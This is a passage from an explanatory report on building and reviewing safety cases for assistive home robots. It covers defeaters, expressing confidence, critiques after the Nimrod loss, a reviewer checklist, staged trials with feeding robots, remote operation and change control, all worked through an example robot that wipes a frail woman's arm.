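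Hawkins wants developers to look for defeaters each time they add a level to the argument, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. They can respond to a defeater in five ways: show that it is wrong, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, give the operator a duty and require evidence that the operator carries it out, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use. In his example of an insulin pump, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. The hazard log doesn't mention allergies, so the developer adds the hazard and a new claim about it. Hawkins illustrates the method on this one simplified case and has not yet tested it on a complex system.

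For the robot, one defeater is that the evidence for the 4 N limit came from the robot's own force sensor, which may read low. The developer could answer this by unplugging that sensor, putting a separately calibrated one under the manikin's skin, and repeating 200 strokes in varied arm positions. If the highest recorded force were 3.8 N, the spring would have kept the force within the limit without the robot's sensor. This answer would hold only for approved pads, because the thicker pad would add 2 N.

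The chipped cup needs a different response because the ISO force limits assume a blunt surface, and a camera can't reliably find a small chip in a china rim. The developer therefore narrows the claim by removing glass and china from the list of objects. The robot takes cups only from one low shelf, which the carer stocks with plastic ones. This is a loss for the woman if she prefers her tea in china, and the provider now has to make sure somebody checks the shelf.

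The last defeater is that nobody has measured how much repeated rubbing skin like hers can take. The pain studies excluded people like her, and the tests on pigs' feet involved single blows. The developer can't settle this before the woman uses the robot. The estimated drag of 2 N makes an injury unlikely but doesn't rule one out, so the safety case declares the defeater open. The entry should record what is unknown, why going ahead is still reasonable, who accepted the doubt, and what would reverse the decision. Here, wiping stops if the nurse's early skin checks find a tear or purple patches. The woman and her daughter should hear this in plain words before they agree.

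Declaring a doubt is defensible here because an injury would probably show early, while it was still small and treatable, but it doesn't make every risk acceptable. If the open question were whether the robot could topple onto her, the developer would have to answer it first.

### How to state confidence

A developer can express the remaining doubt as a number, as a grade or as a list of reasons.

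Small doubts about subclaims can add up to a large doubt about the top claim. If the top claim needs ten subclaims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, assuming the doubts are independent. Averaging the probabilities can hide a weak subclaim. If nine subclaims each have a 99% chance of being true and one has a 20% chance, the average is 91%, but the chance that all ten are true is only 18% under the same assumption. Some of the probabilities are also guesses. A developer can estimate a miss rate by counting misses, but can't use a count to justify being "95% sure that the hazard list is complete".

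A risk estimate can also leave out the chance that the whole argument is wrong. Strigini (2023) observed in a workshop talk that carefully verified demonstrations of safety are sometimes wrong, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Suppose the case puts the yearly risk of death at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 6 in 100,000, six times the ceiling in the top claim. An independent check of the argument might reduce this risk substantially, whereas a more precise calculation within the argument would make little difference.

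Grades are easier to read. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six, from T0, for no substantiated trustworthiness, to T5, for trustworthiness that lasts as the system changes. Each grade applies to a particular system, task and environment, which should stop a company from using a grade earned for fetching to advertise a robot for wiping. But a grade doesn't show why a robot's trustworthiness is in doubt. Two robots could have the same grade, one because its detector is weak and the other because its alarm is unreliable, and a care provider would need to respond differently to each.

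Kim and colleagues separate formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical evidence. For the example robot, the guard's calculation could come with a formal guarantee, the detector's miss rate is statistical, and the nurse's observations are empirical. Reviewers can use these categories to decide what sort of check to make. The categories don't rank the claims, since the guard's guarantee is only as reliable as the camera's distance estimate.

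A list of answered and open defeaters, with reasons but no numbers, keeps each doubt visible and helps reviewers decide what to do about it. But it gives no threshold for acceptance, and two careful reviewers may reach opposite decisions from it. For a home robot, it is probably most useful to give numbers where someone has counted something, give written reasons everywhere else, and leave out an overall score.

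### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

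Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) describes how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base took no part, and very few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or reduced. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the inquiry also found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A care provider could likewise assume that a robot is safe because it has delivered 10,000 cups of water.

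Nancy Leveson of MIT, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, argued in a 2014 mailing-list discussion (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*) that safety cases in general invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, and their reviewers are prone to the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

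Leveson had practical objections too. A regulator would have to judge any kind of argument a company might submit, and she doubted she could do that well herself. It would also need far more staff. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as offshore rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She also saw little evidence that safety cases work better than detailed rules. Civil aviation uses such rules, and some of the best accident records come from industries that do.

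Some supporters of safety cases accept that last point. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value poor. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so their admission carries some weight. The research they found consisted largely of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects.

### Replies to the critics

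In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil for HSE after Piper Alpha, responds to Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger, and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging each case. He also objects that Leveson gave no source for her statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. But the North Sea figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, after safety cases became compulsory, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

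Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing the safety case. But the review covered perceived benefits, which people may overestimate after spending a year on a document.

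Habli and colleagues argue that the poor evidence for safety cases doesn't show that they fail, since hardly any safety method has good evidence behind it. Such evidence is hard to gather because major accidents are rare, companies don't share data, and no company will develop the same system twice for comparison. Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives for the same money and effort.

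Leveson contends that following a required process is not open to confirmation bias, because nobody chooses which evidence to present. But somebody still has to decide whether its rules suit the system, and a regime of rules has no place to record that decision, as Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, pointed out earlier in the same discussion. This point is strong for assistive robots because the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 predates the spread of learned policies. However, Rae was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently uses safety cases properly. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50.

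Another remedy is to argue from what could go wrong. Haddon-Cave, who considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, proposed renaming them "risk cases" and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. Hawkins's search for defeaters has the same purpose. Neither change removes bias, since a developer can list weak defeaters and answer them all, but both give a reviewer something specific to challenge.

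Wilkinson's reply to the bias objection relies on a strong regulator, and a home robot may not have one. No authority has to accept the example robot's safety case before the robot starts work. The care provider therefore has to find people to challenge the case, ideally an engineer, a nurse and someone who uses a walking frame, none of them paid by the developer. Several small providers could share the cost. Without such a review, writing the case may still help the developer think, but an outsider should give the finished document little weight.

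### A reviewer's procedure

The order in which reviewers read the material matters if they are prone to confirmation bias. Rae suggested experiments to test whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe makes them worse at finding faults. Until we know, it seems sensible for reviewers to read the doubts first.

1. Before opening the safety case, visit the home, meet the woman and the carer, and write your own list of ways the robot could hurt her. It is much harder to think of new hazards after reading the developer's list.
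2. Read the top claim, the assumptions and the open defeaters. If the claim describes a different person, home or software release, stop there and send the case back.
3. Compare your list with the developer's. Ask about every hazard that appears only on yours.
4. Choose the three hazards that worry you most and trace each one from the hazard list to the safeguard, the original test record and the carer's daily routine. For a torn forearm, this means checking the spring, the force readings and the pad that is on the robot today.
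5. Ask for what the document leaves out: failed tests and what changed after them, unedited video, complaints, near misses, and the names and roles of the people who looked for hazards.
6. Make your own table of shared causes and ask the developer to provoke two of them while you watch. Choose them on the day.
7. Speak to the carer without the developer or the manager present. Ask what happens if the robot stops with the pad on her arm, then ask to see it done on a dummy.
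8. Write down your decision, your reasons and what would change your mind. You can accept the case, accept a narrower claim, send it back or refuse it.

Missing calibration records or a confusing diagram are reasons to send a case back. So is a case with no open defeaters, since the developer has probably stopped looking. Any of the following would justify refusal until the developer or provider has put it right:

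- The main evidence of safety is that the robot completes its tasks or has not yet hurt anyone.
- A hazard that could kill or seriously injure her has no working safeguard, or nobody is responsible for it.
- Only a learned model stands between her and a serious injury.
- The case multiplies the failure rates of safeguards that share a sensor, a power supply or a person.
- Nobody can say what the robot should do if it fails halfway through a wipe.
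- The developer refuses to show the failed tests.
- The carers who will work beside the robot have never heard of the safety case.

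## From supervised trials to daily use

When reviewers accept the example robot's safety case, much of the evidence in it still comes from manikins and short tests. Nobody yet knows how the woman will behave when the robot wipes her arm for the hundredth time. The developer and the care provider can find out by giving the robot more freedom in stages, each with its own narrow safety claim.

### Five stages

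Some researchers already work in stages. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests of a feeding robot with nine able-bodied people and then with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. The first author also tried it on himself over a long period, and Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, used it at home. In a trial protocol by Ding for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, participants train before the robot arm is mounted on their wheelchair, a table or a stand for everyday tasks.

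The table applies the idea to the running example, with illustrative figures.

| Stage | New evidence | What permits the next stage | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manikin | Pressing and sideways forces; what happens in a power cut | No force above 4 N; the pad lifts away in all 2,190 provoked snatches | A reading that nobody can explain |
| Healthy volunteers | How living arms move; whether people understand the prompts | 20 people, 50 strokes each, and no mark on anyone's skin the next morning | A mark, or a volunteer who can't stop the robot |
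| Care recipients, with a supervisor at the stop button | Fragile skin, slow reactions, real refusals | 40 sessions, on good and bad days, in which the supervisor never had to prevent harm | A skin tear, or a stop that prevented one |
| Her home, with remote support | Her rooms, her internet connection and the carer's routine | Eight weeks with every alert answered and no warning sign over its threshold | An unanswered alert, or a hazard missing from the list |
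| Ordinary use | Rare events and slow changes, such as less walking | A new assessment every six months | A lapsed condition in the top claim |

Trials with healthy volunteers can show that a robot's prompt is confusing, but not that the way it wipes someone is suitable for a frail person. *Physical Twins* (2026) argues that training data for care robots must include people with conditions such as muscular dystrophy, because their posture and movements differ greatly from those of able-bodied people. Test data also lack people with these conditions.

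In the third stage, the supervisor's interventions can mask the robot's failures. If she presses the stop button five times and nobody gets hurt, the lack of injuries is partly due to her. Each press therefore needs a note of what would probably have happened without it. Even 40 sessions without a press are consistent with a failure rate of about 7% per session, by the rule of three. This stage is mainly for finding problems that the earlier stages could not reveal.

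*Promoting arm movement practice with a novel wheelchair armrest early after stroke* describes a trial of a non-robotic device, in which patients made an average of over 3,000 extra arm movements in 12 days. A strap scraped the skin of one early participant's forearm, a problem that a few movements in a laboratory might never have revealed. The team added padding, gave that participant a cotton sleeve, and saw no more abrasions.

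A robot that fails should go back to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If the pad presses too hard, the robot should return to tests on the manikin. If the carer missed an alert because of a flat phone battery, the provider can fix the procedure and restart the eight weeks at home.

### How much to ask of frail people

It would be wrong to ask a frail woman to snatch her arm away 50 times during a wipe to gather evidence, because a manikin can supply the same data without risking her skin. A frail person should take part only when a question can't be answered with a manikin, a simulation or a sturdier volunteer, and only once the earlier stages have made serious injury very unlikely. Someone independent of the developer should set the stopping rules in advance and have the power to end the trial. Participants must also be free to leave without losing their usual care.

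Too much protection during trials also creates risks. If every trial excludes people with fragile skin, the robot will first touch such a person after it goes on sale, probably without a nurse in the room. The pain studies behind the ISO contact limits also excluded such people. It is fairer to include frail people before the robot goes on sale, but late in the trials and in small numbers.

### Feeding robots in homes and cafeterias

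*FEAST* (2025) describes a five-day test of a feeding robot in the homes of two community researchers, disabled people who had helped to design it. After one practice meal each, they ate six more meals between them, during which experimenters intervened 18 times. Seven interventions were due to a network fault that blocked commands, and four to a damaged marker that the robot needed to find the mug. An average of three interventions per meal would mean nine a day for someone eating three meals, though the last meal required only one.

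The robot delivered 70 of 76 bites successfully and wiped a mouth five times without a failure. The wiping result is encouraging, but the example robot touches the woman five times in a single morning.

Users could change the robot's settings by asking in ordinary language. When one user asked for a button to end each sip, the language model applied the change to the fork and the wiper too. The user found this out by asking the robot about its settings. The model could only choose values within ranges the team had set, so a misunderstanding could not make the arm move faster than its designers allowed. It could add only pauses, waits for a gesture and tested retreats.

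One user dipped their head when leaning forward for a sip, and the robot registered this as the nod that meant "finished" and moved away too soon. The other user could not see the screen while the wiper was at their mouth, so they could not check what the robot was waiting for.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) reports a trial in which six people each ate one meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Researchers intervened 24 times in about five hours of eating, between one and ten times per person. One of the six, a man with quadriplegia, then ate ten meals with the robot over five days at home. In six of those meals, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites without him steering it. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from dependent to needing supervision, which meant a caregiver still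 had to be on standby.

While the arm approached the face, software stopped it if the measured force exceeded 1 N, far below the 65 N at which the breakaway spoon holder snaps.

Light reflecting off the man's forehead interfered with the face detector, so he had a caregiver put a cap on him. When the detector remained unreliable, he stopped using it and changed the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. His solution was ingenious, but a safety case would need separate evidence for it because the robot no longer checked where his face was.

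Other settings have had even less testing. *RAF-HI* describes the first use of a feeding robot with hospital inpatients, two people on a spinal injury floor. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes restaurants as a largely unexplored setting.

### Longer use by disabled people

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day study of one man at home. He controlled a Stretch 3 robot, an earlier version of the Stretch 4, with sleeves that read electrical signals from his forearm muscles. He completed 11 tasks, including drinking and wiping surfaces. The researchers typically had to retrain the software that interpreted his signals twice a day, and after a sleepless night he seemed to miss several cues. A laser scanner slowed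 the robot's base near obstacles, but no similar system protected him from its arm. He watched the arm through cameras, and a researcher stayed nearby, ready to stop it.

*Independence in the Home* (2023) reports that Henry Evans steered a Stretch robot with head movements for seven days. He completed all 17 set tasks, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or the room. His time on a task he repeated daily fell by 47% over the week. Evans also co-wrote *Robots for Humanity*, with Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, about another home deployment of a Stretch, so a good part of this literature is based on one unusually experienced user.

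*FEAST*, Nanavati and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Independence in the Home* together cover 37 person-days from at most ten people, counting every day on which somebody used the robot. Even if none of those days had involved an injury, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the injury rate at about 8% of days, which is far too high to support the top claim.

Wheelchair-mounted arms have a longer record. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 14 people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. They had each used a JACO arm for at least three months, over 1,200 person-days in total, and ten used it daily. All 14 felt safe. But 32 people had received an arm during the study, and those who had stopped using it were probably less likely to answer. In *Social impact of the JACO wheelchair-mounted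 robotic arm*, Atigossou, Faieta and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 users and 11 family carers and found positive effects, negative effects and, in some cases, no effect.

This record supports using robots for fetching more than for wiping. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, participants thought a robotic arm was ideal for reaching and retrieving but less suited to dressing or bathing. JACO users also direct the arm themselves, whereas the woman's robot in the example chooses its own movements.

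Better figures may come from *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, a study of up to 15 people with tetraplegia that began recruiting in April 2025. Its published protocol contains no results yet. Manufacturers could help sooner by publishing users' hours of use, stops and injuries. According to The Robot Report, over a thousand people in 23 countries have piloted a Stretch since 2020, so these data for Stretch users would provide far more evidence than all the home studies together.

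### Remote operators

In the fourth stage, a remote operator can free a stuck robot without anyone travelling to the home, but the delay is too long for the operator to replace an emergency stop. Suppose the video takes 0.4 s to arrive, the operator reacts in 0.7 s and the command takes 0.1 s to return. At 0.6 m/s, the robot travels 0.72 m in those 1.2 s and another 0.36 m while stopping, so it covers more than a metre after the danger appears. At 0.1 m/s, the total is about 16 cm.

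The robot should therefore limit its speed to 0.1 m/s whenever a remote operator is driving, and its own scanner must still be able to stop it. It should also stop if the connection drops. In the system built by Nanavati and colleagues, the arm stopped if it went 0.5 s without an all-clear signal from a program on the robot's computer. Remote wiping is a bad idea even at low speed, because a pad moving at 5 cm/s would travel 6 cm in 1.2 s, and the hazard analysis allows only 5 cm of dragging.

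Operators also need practice. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), participants practised remote control for 30 minutes and the other methods for 10. The operator in *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), a disabled man who used a four-legged robot at home, needed time to get to know the objects before most tasks. Henry Evans found the robot no harder to control through its cameras than in direct view, but he knew the house. A stranger in a call centre doesn't know that the woman keeps her walking frame behind the chair. The provider should have each operator practise on a copy of her room layout, and count operators' errors as well as the robot's.

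A remote operator can also see into her living room, perhaps while she is half dressed. The camera feed should stay off until she or the carer accepts a call, and the robot should say aloud who is watching. She may be unable to answer after a fall, so she and her daughter need to decide beforehand whether an operator may look if she hasn't replied within, say, 30 seconds. Some people would rather wait for the carer than let a stranger look in.

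### Recent accidents

The accidents that reach the news mostly involve humanoids at public shows. On 3 February 2026, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in a shopping centre in Chengdu, China, and both fell, the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported, citing the news agency Yonhap. The spectator went to hospital, and the organisers stopped the show. Witnesses said the spectator had been trying to get out of the robot's way.

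NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 that kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. A month earlier, a robot at a school sports day in the same region fell over and began kicking towards nearby performers.

None of these robots was assisting anyone, and an injury rate can't be calculated from the accidents without knowing how many hours the robots were in use. The accidents can still show that a hazard is real. The Chengdu collision resembles the case of the woman who steps back from an approaching robot, because trying to avoid the machine contributed to the collision. The Xinjiang complaint is a reminder that a stop button protects people only if someone is ready to press it. A developer should check that the hazard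 list includes both hazards.

News reports are a poor guide to injuries in care, because a skin tear in a private living room doesn't make a popular video.

### Warning signs before an injury

The provider can look for trouble in events that happen more often than injuries. The table gives illustrative thresholds for the example robot.

| Warning sign | Review within a day | Stop the task at once |
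|---|---|---|
| Peak pressing force | The weekly average is 0.5 N higher than in the first month | One stroke above 4 N |
| Protective stops | Six in a week, when two are usual | A stop that leaves the pad on her skin |
| Refusals | Twice her usual share of wipes, or none in four weeks | The pad takes more than 1 second to leave her skin |
| Carer overrides | Two in a week | One that prevented an injury |
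| Missed people | Twice in a month, the scanner finds her when the detector did not | The robot touches her after missing her |

The carer can do the daily check of the force sensor by having the robot press the pad on a kitchen scale, which reads about 410 g at 4 N.

A threshold for weekly protective stops has to balance false alarms against slow detection. If stops are independent and average two a week, six or more will occur by chance in about one week in 60. But if the true rate doubles to four a week, it will take nearly five weeks on average to see a week with six or more. A threshold of five reduces this to under three weeks, but causes a false alarm about every 19 weeks. For a robot that touches fragile skin, the extra false alarms are probably worth it.

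A low count can also be a bad sign. The woman may have stopped refusing because she has given up, and the carer may have stopped overriding the robot because nobody is watching it. This is why the table includes a review if she hasn't refused a wipe in four weeks. The provider should also divide each count by the number of wipes or hours of movement, or a week with less use will look like an improvement.

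These thresholds are guesses at first, because the home studies are too small to show which signs come before an injury. The manufacturer should pool the records from all its robots and use them to revise the thresholds. The law may require some serious incidents to be reported, but most of these signs will appear well before an incident that serious.

### Change control

Changes to a robot can invalidate safety evidence without anyone noticing. After the first participant's meal in the campus trial by Nanavati and colleagues, a software patch made the robot 66% faster. At the same mass, that multiplies collision energy by about 2.8, so results from the slower robot can't support a claim about the faster one. The arm, lift and base of the Stretch 4 move twice as fast as those of the Stretch 3, according to The Robot Report, so the 12 days recorded by Yang and colleagues provide little evidence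 about the effects of a bump from the newer model.

The developer should record which parts, software and human abilities each piece of evidence in the safety case depends on. When one of these changes, the developer can look up which evidence no longer applies.

Retraining the policy invalidates the tests of which actions the robot chooses, including tests of the many ways to say "take this away". The measured rate of needless refusals and the usual levels of the warning signs are no longer valid either. The evidence for the spring, the braking distances and the fixed speed cap remains valid if nobody has altered them. A better average score is not enough to approve the new policy. Suppose the old policy failed 12 of 300 test requests and the new one fails 8, but the old policy handled 3 of those 8 correctly. If one of the three involves the walking frame, the update should wait.

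Before the new policy controls the robot, it can run for a week alongside the old one while the robot records what the new policy would have done. This can reveal strange choices, but it can't show how the woman would react to them. A supervisor should therefore be present when the new policy first moves the robot, and the old policy should stay on the robot so that the manager can restore it.

**A new gripper** affects more of the mechanical evidence. Suppose it is 4 cm longer. The tests of corners, grip and release no longer apply, and neither do the force measurements if the gripper holds the wiping pad. With the arm stretched out, the downward force needed to tip the robot falls from about 157 N to 145 N, before counting any extra weight. A guard that still uses the old length will let the gripper come within 26 cm of the walking frame instead of 30 cm. The policy may also perform worse,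 because its training images show the old gripper.

If the technician moves a camera while fitting the gripper, the camera's calibration is also no longer valid. In the home trial by Nanavati and colleagues, transport damaged a screw hole in the camera housing. They calculate that, because the distance between camera and plate varied from meal to meal, an error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in the camera's angle could put the fork 5 mm off centre. For an object 1 m away, the same tilt, if uncorrected, would cause an error of 5 cm. The robot therefore returns to testing on the manikin, although the carer's response times and the record of the woman's refusals remain useful.

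**A decline in her balance** won't appear in the software log, because the robot hasn't changed. The evidence about the pad and her seated wipes may still hold. But the approach distances, the waiting time at doorways, the assumption that she won't use the robot as a handrail and the limit on pushing force while she stands are no longer valid. If her weight now acts 5 cm in front of her heels instead of 8 cm, a steady push of 27 N at a height of 1 m can tip her backwards, compared with 43 N before.

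The carer's Monday check is meant to catch this. A robot could help by running a standard test, such as timing her as she stands up from a chair. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) compared a robot's measurements in such tests with those of reference instruments. Some older participants had trouble hearing or understanding its instructions, and once it failed to say "You can start", so a therapist had to step in. A poor result from the robot is a good reason to call a physiotherapist, but the carer should still do the check even if the result is good.

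Under the top claim, the robot now moves only while the woman is seated. After the physiotherapist assesses her, the developer can set a slower approach and a greater distance, and test them with a supervisor beside her. If she can no longer stand safely near a moving robot at any speed, the restriction becomes permanent, and the developer has to state that in the claim.
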